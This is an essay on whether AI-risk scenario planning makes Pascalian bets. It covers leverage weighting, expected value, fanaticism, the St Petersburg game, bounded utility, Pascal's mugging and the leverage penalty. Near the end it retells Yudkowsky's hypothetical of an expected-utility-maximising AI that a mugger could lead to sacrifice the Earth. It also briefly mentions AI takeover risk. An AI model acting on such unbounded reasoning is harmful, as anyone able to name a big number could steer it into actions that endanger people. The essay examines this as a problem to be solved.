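# Tiny Probabilities and Claims of Great Leverage: When AI Scenario Planning Becomes Pascalian

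## Probability, leverage and what makes a bet Pascalian

Leverage weighting is a method for choosing which possible futures to prepare for, and some people who work on the risks of advanced AI use it to decide how to spend their time and money. Nobody knows when AI systems will be able to do all of AI research without human help, or which companies and governments will be ahead when that happens. So planners describe several scenarios, such as full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, by 2035 or by 2045, and assign each a probability. They also estimate each scenario's leverage, which is how much their own efforts would matter in it. They then multiply leverage by probability and favour the scenario with the largest product, which may not be the most likely one.

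If leverage has no upper limit, the method can rank a scenario that almost certainly won't happen above one that probably will. Bets of this kind are called Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician who argued that even a slim chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better gamble. Whether AI planners now make Pascalian bets depends on where their leverage figures come from and on what "Pascalian" means, since people use the word in several ways.

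### Expected value

Expected value is the standard tool for comparing gambles. As Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, an option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under expected value theory, one option is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. Suppose a funder can pay for a health programme that will certainly save 100 lives, or for research that has one chance in a thousand of saving a million lives and will otherwise save nobody. The programme has an expected value of 100 lives and the research has an expected value of 1,000, so the theory favours the research, even though it will fail in 999 cases out of 1,000.

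Many people dislike that verdict, but such verdicts are hard to avoid altogether. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that anyone who accepts a minimal principle of rationality must, in real circumstances, very often rank options by expected value, and so must sometimes give great weight to probabilities that look small. But Tarsney leaves people free to decline gambles that are extreme enough.

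Leverage weighting is the same calculation done in two stages. The planner first works out how much good their efforts would do within each scenario, then weights the answer by how likely the scenario is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines leverage in this way, as expected impact given a scenario. For efforts to stop AI systems from seizing control, it multiplies two quantities: how far the efforts reduce the risk of a takeover, and how valuable the future would be without one. In general form:

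expected gain = P × D × V

P is the probability of the scenario. D is the chance, within that scenario, that the planner's work brings about the better outcome instead of the worse one. V is the stakes, meaning the difference in value between the two outcomes. Leverage is D × V.

D is easy to confuse with the chance that things go badly whatever the planner does. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited resources), tells a story in which a stranger uses the second in place of the first. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a stranger wins any expected-value argument by promising a large enough payoff. In the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for the victim's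 wallet. The victim puts the chance that the stranger can do it at one in a "bajillion". The stranger replies that the fates of ten bajillion people depend on the coin, and that this can't be a mugging because the probability of hell is 50 percent.

Nobody should pay him. The 50 percent is real, but the decision depends on the probability that handing over the wallet changes where everyone ends up. In the formula, P is 1, since everybody knows the toss will happen, and V is vast, but D is one in a bajillion (strictly, half that, because the coin might have landed heads anyway). The probability of disaster is an upper limit on D, since nobody can avert a disaster that wasn't coming, but a high upper limit doesn't make D large.

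A commenter on the essay pointed out that people who set out to prevent an AI catastrophe have some chance of helping to cause one, and that they disagree about which interventions do so. D therefore has to be the chance of turning the bad outcome into the good one minus the chance of doing the reverse, and it can be negative.

### Where high leverage comes from

Leverage is the product of a probability and a value, so a large figure can come from either factor. A leverage of 1,000 could mean a one-in-ten chance of securing something worth 10,000 units, or a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing something worth a quadrillion. A planner who writes down only the 1,000 leaves out the two factors, which a critic would most want to know.

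If D is large, high leverage is an ordinary reason to act. Someone who knows the people who will make a decision, and has worked on the question for years, has more reason to prepare for that decision than for one they can't influence. Most of the leverage in Forethought's comparison is of this kind. Forethought estimated the value of a future without AI takeover for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated. The 2035 scenario was about 30 to 50 percent more valuable than the 2027 one, and 55 to 90 percent more valuable than the 2045 one. Because these values differ by less than a factor of two, the comparison depends largely on how much risk a given person could remove. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario has higher leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it by more than about one and a half points there.

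Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet that test. It was less convinced that funders do, because large sums take time to spend well. So leverage depends on both the scenario and the person, and two people who agree on every probability can still be right to prepare for different futures. The value estimates are also guesses. Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario highest.

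A bet is suspect when V is enormous and D is tiny. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger draws on research about human extinction and humanity's long-term potential in order to exploit a descendant of Pascal's who maximises expected utility. If humanity survives for a very long time, so many people might live that V can make up for almost any shortfall in D. The stakes may well be real, but a planner who relies on them no longer needs an effective plan, which is a reason to be wary of the result.

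Let a leverage of 1 stand for what a planner could achieve in a fairly likely scenario, one with a probability of 0.30. The expected gain is then 0.30. A scenario with a probability of 0.001 has a higher expected gain if its leverage is above 300, and a one-in-a-million scenario does if its leverage is above 300,000. In general, the break-even leverage is 0.30 divided by the unlikely scenario's probability, so any scenario with a probability above zero can have the higher expected gain if its leverage is large enough.

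D alone often can't supply such figures, because it is a probability and can't exceed 1. If the planner's leverage of 1 in the likely scenario comes from a one percent chance of making the difference and stakes of 100, D in another scenario can be at most a hundred times higher. With equal stakes, then, no scenario less probable than 0.003 can overtake the likely one. For the one-in-a-million scenario to overtake it, V must be more than 3,000 times larger, even if the planner is certain to succeed.

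D has more room to grow if it starts out smaller. A person with a one-in-a-million chance of mattering in the likely scenario could in principle be a million times more likely to matter in an unlikely one. But that claim is about a particular person's influence, so a critic can ask which decision they would affect and why anyone would listen to them. V has no natural upper limit, and its largest values concern a far future that nobody can check.

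The multipliers that AI strategists publish are much smaller than this. *Timelines to what?*, for example, uses multipliers from only a third to three, and allows that they may be totally wrong. But the arithmetic doesn't limit their size. If nothing else constrains the leverage figure, a planner can make any scenario rank first by choosing a large enough multiplier, and a rival can do the same for a different scenario, so the ranking depends on who picks the larger number.

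### Three complaints under one name

Critics who call a bet Pascalian may be objecting that its probability is too small, that the probability estimate lacks evidence, or that whoever makes the claim is free to raise the payoff. One of these objections can apply to a bet when the others don't.

A low probability is by itself a weak reason to dismiss a risk, at least down to about one in a million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, gives examples of risks this remote that people take seriously. Jet engines fail roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of it. Pilots still rehearse engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off, and nobody thinks they are wrong to do so. The chance of an asteroid large enough to devastate the planet hitting it is around one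 in a million to one in ten million per century, and most people are glad that somebody is looking for such asteroids. The essay leaves open whether a different rule should apply at 10⁻⁶⁰.

It also shows that whether a probability counts as "tiny" depends partly on how finely someone divides up the action. Crossing a road once without looking might carry an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury, which looks negligible. At that rate, someone who did it daily for fifty years would have about a one-in-seven chance of being hurt, so the habit is plainly dangerous.

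Lack of evidence is a more serious fault. A commenter on the same essay, whom others in the thread call Richard, imagined ever larger elections. The chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly in proportion to the number of people the result affects, so the case for voting is about as good with a billion people as with a million, even though the probability is a thousand times smaller. That estimate is based on well-understood models. If good astronomical data showed that a tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, he would accept that number too. He reserves "Pascalian" for probabilities that are more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

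Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two offers and stipulates that they have equal expected value. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of sick children and promises, for the same pocket change, to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer, and he thinks many people would do the same. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits his picture of the world, whereas the magic could only work if that picture were badly wrong. If that reaction is sound, the size of the probability can't be what separates the two offers.

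Another commenter on the essay about small probabilities preferred to adjust the probability itself. They would discount a shaky estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then treat the result like any other probability. I think this is the more natural approach for planners who already multiply probabilities by stakes, but a fixed discount doesn't protect them from someone who can always claim higher stakes.

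The remaining complaint is that the mugger can raise the payoff to offset any probability he is given. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), the mugger first gets Pascal to state the probability that the mugger will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion. Only then does the mugger ask for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day, and promise a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Had Pascal given a probability a billion times lower, the mugger could have promised a billion times more. Kaczmarek's warlord can't do that so long as she sticks to the medicine, because the number of ill children is limited.

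A payoff that someone can raise at will can cause trouble even when the probability isn't tiny. Suppose a planner has decent evidence for giving an AI scenario a probability of five percent, which is too high to be called Pascalian. A leverage multiplier of six gives that scenario the same weight as a 30 percent scenario with no multiplier, and if the six rests only on the planner's own judgement, it could as easily have been ten. This seems the most serious problem for AI scenario planning, because the probabilities often aren't tiny and the leverage figures usually come from the people who use them.

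### Fanaticism

In decision theory, a rule for ranking gambles is fanatical if, for any sure prize, however good, and any probability, however small, there is some finite prize so large that the rule ranks that chance of winning it above the sure prize. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* uses the word in nearly this way and traces it to work by Bostrom and Beckstead in 2011 and 2013. Beckstead and Thomas call the property recklessness.

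Wilkinson imagines having $2,000 to give away. One charity would use it to buy malaria nets and would certainly prevent one death. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, in the hope that blissful minds could then live on indefinitely. Even if the donation had only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making this happen, expected value theory would favour the research, provided that enough lives were at stake. Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

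Beckstead and Thomas prove that fanaticism and unlimited value are equivalent under expected value theory. If value has no upper limit, then for any sure prize and any n, some other prize is worth more than n times as much, so a one-in-n chance of it has the higher expected value. Conversely, if no prize is worth more than n times the sure one, no chance smaller than one in n can beat it. Leverage weighting is therefore fanatical when leverage has no upper limit.

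The label "fanatical" describes a decision rule, not the temperament of the person who follows it. A calm analyst may be following a fanatical rule, while a campaigner who gives up everything for a cause with even odds of success need not be. A fanatical rule also doesn't make every bet with an astronomical prize worth taking. It guarantees only that some prize would be large enough to justify a long shot, and someone who follows the rule may never be offered one that large.

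Proposals for restraining such a rule fall into four groups. A leverage penalty lowers a claim's prior probability (its probability before any evidence) in proportion to the influence the claim would give the person considering it. A probability floor treats every probability below some threshold as zero. Bounded utility limits the value of any outcome to a fixed maximum. Scepticism towards self-reported leverage means marking down estimates of impact that come from people whose work or funding those estimates support, with the largest markdowns for the largest claims.

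## 1713 to 2009: the St Petersburg game, bounded utility and Pascal's mugging

Mathematicians encountered the problem of unlimited payoffs in a game of chance. On 9 September 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, sent some problems about games to a French colleague, Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In one of them, A throws a die until a six comes up. A pays B one coin if the six comes on the first throw, two coins on the second, four on the third, eight on the fourth, and so on. Bernoulli asked what the game was worth to B and told Montmort to expect something "most curious". Montmort replied that the problem was not difficult, but he never calculated the answer. Richard Pulskamp translated these and other letters on the problem in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013).

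In 1728 Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin, and his version became the St Petersburg game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the name comes from the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg, where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a solution in 1738.

### An infinite price for a modest prize

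A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The player wins one coin if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and in general 2ⁿ⁻¹ coins on toss n. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible outcome adds the same amount to the expected value:

expected value = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum has no limit (modern accounts usually double every prize, so that each term is 1), so anyone who ranks options by expected value should pay any price to play once. Yet three players in four win only one or two coins, and 31 in 32 win 16 coins or fewer. Cramer thought that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

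If the game ends without a prize when heads hasn't come up by the fortieth toss, its expected value is exactly 20 coins. Half of that comes from tosses 21 to 40, although the chance of reaching toss 21 is less than one in a million.

Nicolaus Bernoulli reached the infinite answer by a shortcut. Let x be the value of the coin game. Half the time, the player wins one coin on the first toss. If the first toss is tails, the player faces the same game with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. So x = ½ × 1 + ½ × 2x = x + ½, which no finite number satisfies. The same reasoning applied to the die gives x = −¼. Bernoulli called this a contradiction and took it as a sign that the value was "more than infinity".

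Some people dismiss the game because no bank could cover every prize. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey said that anyone who offered it would be a liar. If the bank's funds are limited, the game's expected value is finite and surprisingly small. With a bank that could pay out at most 2⁴⁰ coins, a little over a trillion, the game would be worth 21 coins. But this solves the problem only for a player who is certain that the funds are limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Hájek and Smithson that if there is any chance the bank would honour every prize, the expected value is still infinite, because one billionth of infinity is infinite. So a player who thinks the offer is almost certainly fraudulent would still, by the expected-value rule, have to pay whatever the bank asks.

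### Ignoring small chances

In February 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli told Montmort that the usual rule of valuing a gamble at its expectation needed an exception. Cases with a very small probability, he wrote, "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they would add a great deal to the expectation. He reasoned that B would always lose by paying an infinite price, since it was "morally impossible", meaning so improbable that a sensible person acts as though it can't happen, that B should fail to throw a six in a finite number of throws. He also thought that when a lottery has a great many tickets and only one or two very large prizes, a ticket is worth less than its share of the prize money. Montmort wouldn't abandon the rule. He kept promising a fuller answer, and in 1716 he asked for more time.

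In a 1728 letter to Cramer, Bernoulli first said how small a chance had to be to count as nothing. He reasoned that a sensible person, who won't pay 20 coins to play, must regard winning 20 coins or more as impossible. The smallest prize above 20 is 32 coins, and the chance of winning 32 or more is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + …, which comes to 1/32. So a chance of 1/32 or less counts as nothing. That leaves the prizes of one, two, four and eight coins, which add half a coin each, so the game is worth 2 coins. By 1732 he was giving the answer as 2½, because he now counted the 16-coin prize, whose chance is exactly 1/32.

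This threshold explains what people will pay for the game, but it is far too high for other decisions. Few people would board an aeroplane that had a 1 in 32 chance of crashing. Bernoulli also admitted that he couldn't justify any exact figure. He wrote that he saw no reason for ignoring a chance of 1 in 100 but not a chance of 1 in 99.

The French naturalist Buffon looked at how people behave to find a probability small enough to ignore. He made the argument in an essay of 1777, translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) as *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. Buffon thought that people fear death more than anything else, so if a healthy person ignores some chance of dying, anyone can ignore an equal chance of anything else. His mortality tables put the odds at 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours. Men of that age, he said, have all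 their reason and experience, yet don't worry that they will die within a day. He concluded that any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less should be treated as zero. If someone insisted on buying a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks, Buffon suggested betting him at even odds that he would die before he won.

Buffon had shown the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who replied in 1762 that mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. Bernoulli thought the principle implied a threshold of 1 in 100,000. Buffon granted that a healthy man's odds were perhaps a little better than 10,000 to 1, but saw no need to lower the threshold that far.

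In a 1785 treatise on majority decisions, the mathematician Condorcet treated a probability of 1 in 144,768 as negligible. It is the difference between two chances of dying suddenly within a week, which he put at 1 in 30,160 for a person of 37 and 1 in 24,960 for a person of 47. He considered the difference negligible because people of 47 are no more anxious about this risk than people of 37.

The value of the St Petersburg game depends little on which of these thresholds is right. With Buffon's threshold, the prizes count up to the thirteenth toss and the game is worth 6½ coins. It is worth 8 with Daniel Bernoulli's and 8½ with Condorcet's. The differences are small because each halving of the threshold brings in only one more prize, which adds half a coin to the game's value. Buffon also had a child play 2,048 games, which paid about five coins each on average.

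A single large bet is different. Suppose a project has one chance in 50,000 of averting a disaster. It is worth nothing by Buffon's rule but has its full expected value by Condorcet's. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old manual for actuaries, calls the cutoff fraction "arbitrary" and does not discuss it further, though it allows that people might find it useful to work out which risks their own temperament lets them disregard.

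The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two further objections to Buffon. First, he concludes that everyone ought to ignore a risk because men of 56 ignore it, which follows only if people's everyday reactions to risk are always rational. Second, a rule that ignores improbable outcomes one at a time can end up ignoring all of them. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so the probability of each order is far below any threshold anyone has proposed, yet one of them has to turn up.

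The idea has nevertheless lasted. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, surveyed the literature and ran an experiment on how small a probability must be before people ignore it. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) recommends discounting very small probabilities to zero whatever the payoff. Later versions of the rule are more careful about which outcomes to group together.

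### Capping or flattening value

Cramer kept the probabilities the same and changed the value of the prizes. He wrote to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1728 that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. A prize of more than 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million) would give him no more pleasure than a prize of 2²⁴. With that cap, the first 24 terms of the sum are worth half a coin each and the rest are worth one coin together, so the game is worth 13 coins.

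Cramer admitted that a hundred million coins would please him more than ten million, though not ten times more. So he also tried assuming that pleasure grows with the square root of the sum, which means it rises more and more slowly but without limit. The game then gives as much pleasure, on average, as receiving 2.9 coins for certain.

Nicolaus Bernoulli objected that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they are almost sure to lose their money, not because a hundred million feels much like ten million. Cramer answered that he wanted a reason that would persuade him to refuse, not an explanation of why people do. He added that his method was more practical, because he could ask himself how much wealth would be enough for him but could never settle at what point a small probability counts as zero.

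Daniel Bernoulli proposed in his 1738 paper that the value of money grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, so that every doubling of a fortune adds the same satisfaction. On this view the game is worth 2 coins to someone who owns nothing and about 6 to someone who owns a thousand. Nicolaus had read a draft and called the theory "most ingenious", but he didn't think it solved the problem. He wanted to know what one player fairly owes another for the chance to play, and he thought the pleasure each gets from money was irrelevant to that.

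In 1934 the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger showed that even if value grows only with the logarithm of the prize, the bank can make the game's expected value infinite again by offering larger prizes. Suppose heads on toss n pays e raised to the power 2ⁿ, where e is about 2.718. The first five prizes are then about 7 coins, 55 coins, 3,000 coins, 9 million coins and 79 trillion coins. The logarithm of each prize is 2ⁿ, so every toss adds 1 to the expected value, and the sum is infinite. The same method works against any curve that rises without limit, however slowly. It doesn't work against Cramer's cap, because no prize is worth more than the cap.

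Whether a cap is reasonable depends on what the prizes are. A cap is easy to believe for money, since one person can buy only so much. But the economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1977 that the prizes could instead be religious or aesthetic experiences, or research with spectacular results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests days in heaven, and says there is no clear reason why each extra day should be worth less. A cap is even harder to accept for lives saved, because the millionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first.

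The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that value must have a ceiling to avoid the paradox. The standard axioms of rational choice also support a ceiling. One of them, continuity, requires that if one option lies between two others in value, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the options are one coin, two coins and a St Petersburg game of infinite value. A mixture of one coin and the game is worth more than two coins if it includes any chance of the game, however small, and only one coin if it includes none, so no mixture is worth exactly two coins. If continuity holds, there can be no such game, and value must have a ceiling. Someone who believes that value has no ceiling can reply that the game is a good reason to reject the axiom.

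### How a ceiling stops a rising offer

A simple bounded utility function is

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k)

Here x is the amount of good and k is a constant that sets how quickly extra good stops mattering. When x is small compared with k, u(x) is close to x/k, so doubling a small good roughly doubles its value. As x grows, u(x) approaches 1 but never reaches it.

If x is the number of happy days and k is 10,000, or about 27 years, one happy day is worth almost exactly 0.0001. Ten thousand days are worth 0.632, fifty thousand are worth 0.993, and a hundred thousand are worth 0.99995, but no number of days is worth as much as 1.

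In Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he gives the mugger one chance in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) of keeping a promise of any size. Without a ceiling on utility, a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth 100 days in expectation, and the mugger can always promise more. If utility is capped at 1 and the wallet is worth 10⁻⁴, the promise is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶, a trillionth as much as the wallet, however many days the mugger offers.

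In general, the victim refuses every offer if the probability is below 1 − exp(−1/k), which here is about 1 in 10,000. This matches Buffon's figure only because of the choice of k. Above that threshold, the function gives sensible results. If the chance that a stranger will keep his word is 1 in 1,000, the victim should hand over the wallet for a promise of at least about 1,054 days. Under plain expected value, the minimum would be 1,000.

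The ceiling has a drawback when the probabilities are high. If the same function is applied to lives, with k at one million, saving ten million lives has a utility of 0.99995 and saving ten billion has a utility of practically 1. Certainly saving ten million people therefore ranks above a 99.99 percent chance of saving ten billion. Philosophers call this timidity, meaning that past a certain point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight loss of probability. A larger k only moves the problem to larger numbers. A ceiling also doesn't rule out fanaticism altogether, since later proofs show that bounded utility can still lead to fanatical choices in common cases.

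### Astronomical stakes

The St Petersburg game was only a thought experiment, but Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2009 dialogue, found stakes of a similar size in the actual future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that every second of delay in spreading through the surrounding supercluster would lose about a hundred trillion potential lives, even if everyone living there were a biological human.

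Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should put safety before speed, even though this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to delay expansion by more than years or decades. An existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, would mean losing the whole future. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

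In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated how many lives are at stake in human extinction, starting with a cautious case in which nobody leaves Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

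Bostrom's larger estimate, which allowed for settling space and for minds that run on computers, was 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gave it only a 1 percent chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. He then wrote that even reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. This understates the result of his own figures, since a hundred billion times a billion is 10²⁰, while 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰.

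In terms of leverage, D is 10⁻²⁰ in this calculation and V is 10⁵⁰. Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet would all have treated such a small D as zero, which would make the whole result zero. A ceiling on value would also undo the result. Unlike Pascal's mugging, though, the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's promise. V comes from astronomy and assumptions about technology, and Bostrom had already divided it by 100 to allow for the chance that he was wrong.

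He chose the tiny D to make a point about V, not to estimate what anyone can achieve, but the result is easy to misuse. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* warns against arguing that the future is so vast that the probability of making a difference can practically be ignored. Balfour's mugger exploits this argument. He asks only for a pint in a quiet pub, and he needs no magic, because he can rely on plausible facts about the long-term future and on realistic, if infinitesimal, chances that an everyday action affects it.

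### Pascal's mugging

The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who posed the problem in a blog post in October 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

Donald Knuth devised the arrow notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three to the power of three and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. The known universe doesn't have enough atoms to write that number out in ordinary digits. Four arrows give a number so much larger that no comparison helps.

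The best-known reply to Pascal's original wager is that for every god who rewards belief there could be another who punishes it, and since the stakes are all infinite, it is easy to say that they cancel out. Finite stakes, like those in the stranger's threat, cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that the stranger might as easily kill the people because he was paid as because he wasn't. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. Even a very small difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, outweighs anything else the victim could care about.

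Another reply in the comments is that anyone who can name a big number can exploit a person known to give in to enormous, unsupported threats. That is a good reason for a person to adopt a policy of refusing, but it doesn't show where the calculation goes wrong. An agent that follows the calculation strictly would weigh the harm of being exploited against 3↑↑↑↑3 lives and pay.

Bostrom retold the story as a dialogue with Pascal himself and added steps that show how the victim is caught. The mugger, who has forgotten his gun, offers to return double the contents of Pascal's wallet the next day, then ten times the contents. Pascal refuses. The mugger gets him to admit that there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will keep his promise, then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the probability falls as the promise grows. He sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back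 a hundred livres for the ten in his wallet, but he thinks it much less likely that the mugger would or could pay 20,000, so the larger offer is no better.

The mugger then claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite amount of happiness, which removes the limit on what he can offer. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. He then loses the argument by putting the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in ten quadrillion, whatever the size of the promise. The mugger calculates an expected surplus of nearly 100 happy days. Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics. He mentions some doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

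Pascal could have stuck to his earlier answer and let his confidence fall as the promise grew. But his confidence would have to fall at least as fast, so that a promise a million times larger was at least a million times less credible, and he would need some reason to think it should fall that fast.

### Why a penalty on complexity doesn't help

Yudkowsky looked for such a reason in Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. Solomonoff induction makes this principle exact by treating each hypothesis as a computer program and measuring its complexity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the same output. The prior probability of the hypothesis is then roughly 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit halves it.

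The stranger's story requires that our world is a simulation, that the computer running it belongs to a world that can simulate arbitrarily many people, and that the stranger is in touch with someone there. Specifying all this takes many bits, which makes the prior extremely small. But these bits are the same whether he threatens ten people or 3↑↑↑↑3, so only the bits that specify the number can lower the prior further as the threat grows.

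Those bits would be enough if every number had to be written out in full. A number N takes about log₂N binary digits, so the prior would be multiplied by about 1/N, which would cancel the stakes. But many huge numbers have short descriptions. Written out in binary, 10¹⁰⁰ takes 333 digits, while the expression "10^100" has six characters, or 48 bits at eight bits each. The penalty for 48 bits is a factor of about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ and the stakes are 10¹⁰⁰, so the product is still more than 10⁸⁵. Adding one more zero to the exponent divides the prior by another 256 and multiplies the stakes by 10⁹⁰⁰. Adding an arrow in Knuth's notation reduces the prior by a similarly small factor and increases the stakes incomparably more. Yudkowsky suggested writing a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, and multiplying the result by 3↑↑↑↑3, which still gives pretty much 3↑↑↑↑3.

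He considered penalising hypotheses for the running time and memory of their programs as well as for the programs' length. This would defeat the mugger, because simulating 3↑↑↑↑3 people takes an enormous amount of computation, but he doubted that the penalty was correct. Simulating a universe full of real galaxies also takes far more computation than simulating one in which the stars are lights painted on a backdrop, so anyone who adopted the penalty would have to believe in the backdrop.

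Yudkowsky said the puzzle was about how to build an AI. A person dismisses the mugger and keeps planning for likely outcomes. An AI that estimated probabilities by some practical version of Solomonoff induction, and chose whatever had the highest expected utility, would have no sense of the ridiculous, and it wouldn't inspect its own code and correct the parts that seemed unreasonable. Tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine everything it did, and a philosopher who tried the mugging on it as a joke could lead it to sacrifice the Earth.

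He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars on such grounds. So he was judging the answer by some standard that Solomonoff induction didn't contain, and he couldn't say what it was. He wondered whether he was ignoring small probabilities altogether or resisting an argument that anyone could make. He had discussed a variant of the problem with three others in 2006 but had no satisfactory solution, and he put it to his readers as an open question.

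### When a large payoff is no objection

By March 2009 Yudkowsky was worried about the opposite mistake. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* he complained that people dismiss gambles with big payoffs as more Pascal's wagers. His main example was cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. When someone says it could bring a thousand more years of life, someone else asks whether that isn't a form of Pascal's wager. The wager's faults were that the probability was tiny and that equally tiny probabilities offered the opposite reward for the same action, not that the reward was large. Someone who calls an argument Pascalian because its payoff is large assumes, without checking, that it has both faults.

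An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum also notes that people sometimes misapply "Pascal's mugging" to any case with high stakes, whatever its probability. The complaint is fair, but people who argue from high stakes are sometimes partly to blame. If they describe the payoff at length and never give a probability, it is reasonable to suspect that their argument depends entirely on the size of the payoff.

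Yudkowsky's two faults are also a way to test Bostrom's calculation. A project has neither fault if there is good evidence that it would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and the 10⁵² lives are then no reason to distrust it. A reduction of 10⁻²⁰ has the first fault by construction and very probably the second. To claim it, a person would have to know that their work is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, by a margin of one in a hundred quintillion. No evidence about the effects of research or politics is nearly that precise, and if the true margin were 10⁻²⁰ in the other direction, the same arithmetic would give an equally large expected harm.

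## 2007 to 2022: penalties on claims of great influence

Pascal's mugger wins if he can increase what he promises faster than his victim's doubt increases. A penalty on complexity doesn't prevent this, because many enormous numbers have short descriptions. In 2007 the economist Robin Hanson answered Yudkowsky's puzzle with a different reason for doubt. He argued that few people can be in a unique position to affect a great many others, and that the more people there are to affect, the rarer that position must be.

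### Why the prior falls as 1/N

Suppose that the fates of N people really do hang on one person's choice. At most about one in N of those concerned can be the person who chooses. So someone who knows only that they are among those concerned should put the chance that it is them at about 1/N. If it is them, N lives are at stake, and the expected number of lives is

N × 1/N = 1

If a mugger raises N from a million to a googolplex (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰), the payoff grows and the prior shrinks by the same factor, so his offer is worth no more than before. Yudkowsky called this discount on the prior the leverage penalty.

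The result still holds if several people share the responsibility. Yudkowsky allowed each person's fate to be settled up to ten times, by up to ten people's decisions each time, so each person has at most 100 others responsible for them. A population of M then has at most 100M pairs of a person and somebody responsible for that person. Anyone responsible for N people accounts for N of these pairs, so at most 100M/N people can be responsible for that many. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/N chance of being one of them, however large the population is.

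Unlike a ceiling on value, the penalty changes what the victim believes and leaves alone what the victim cares about.

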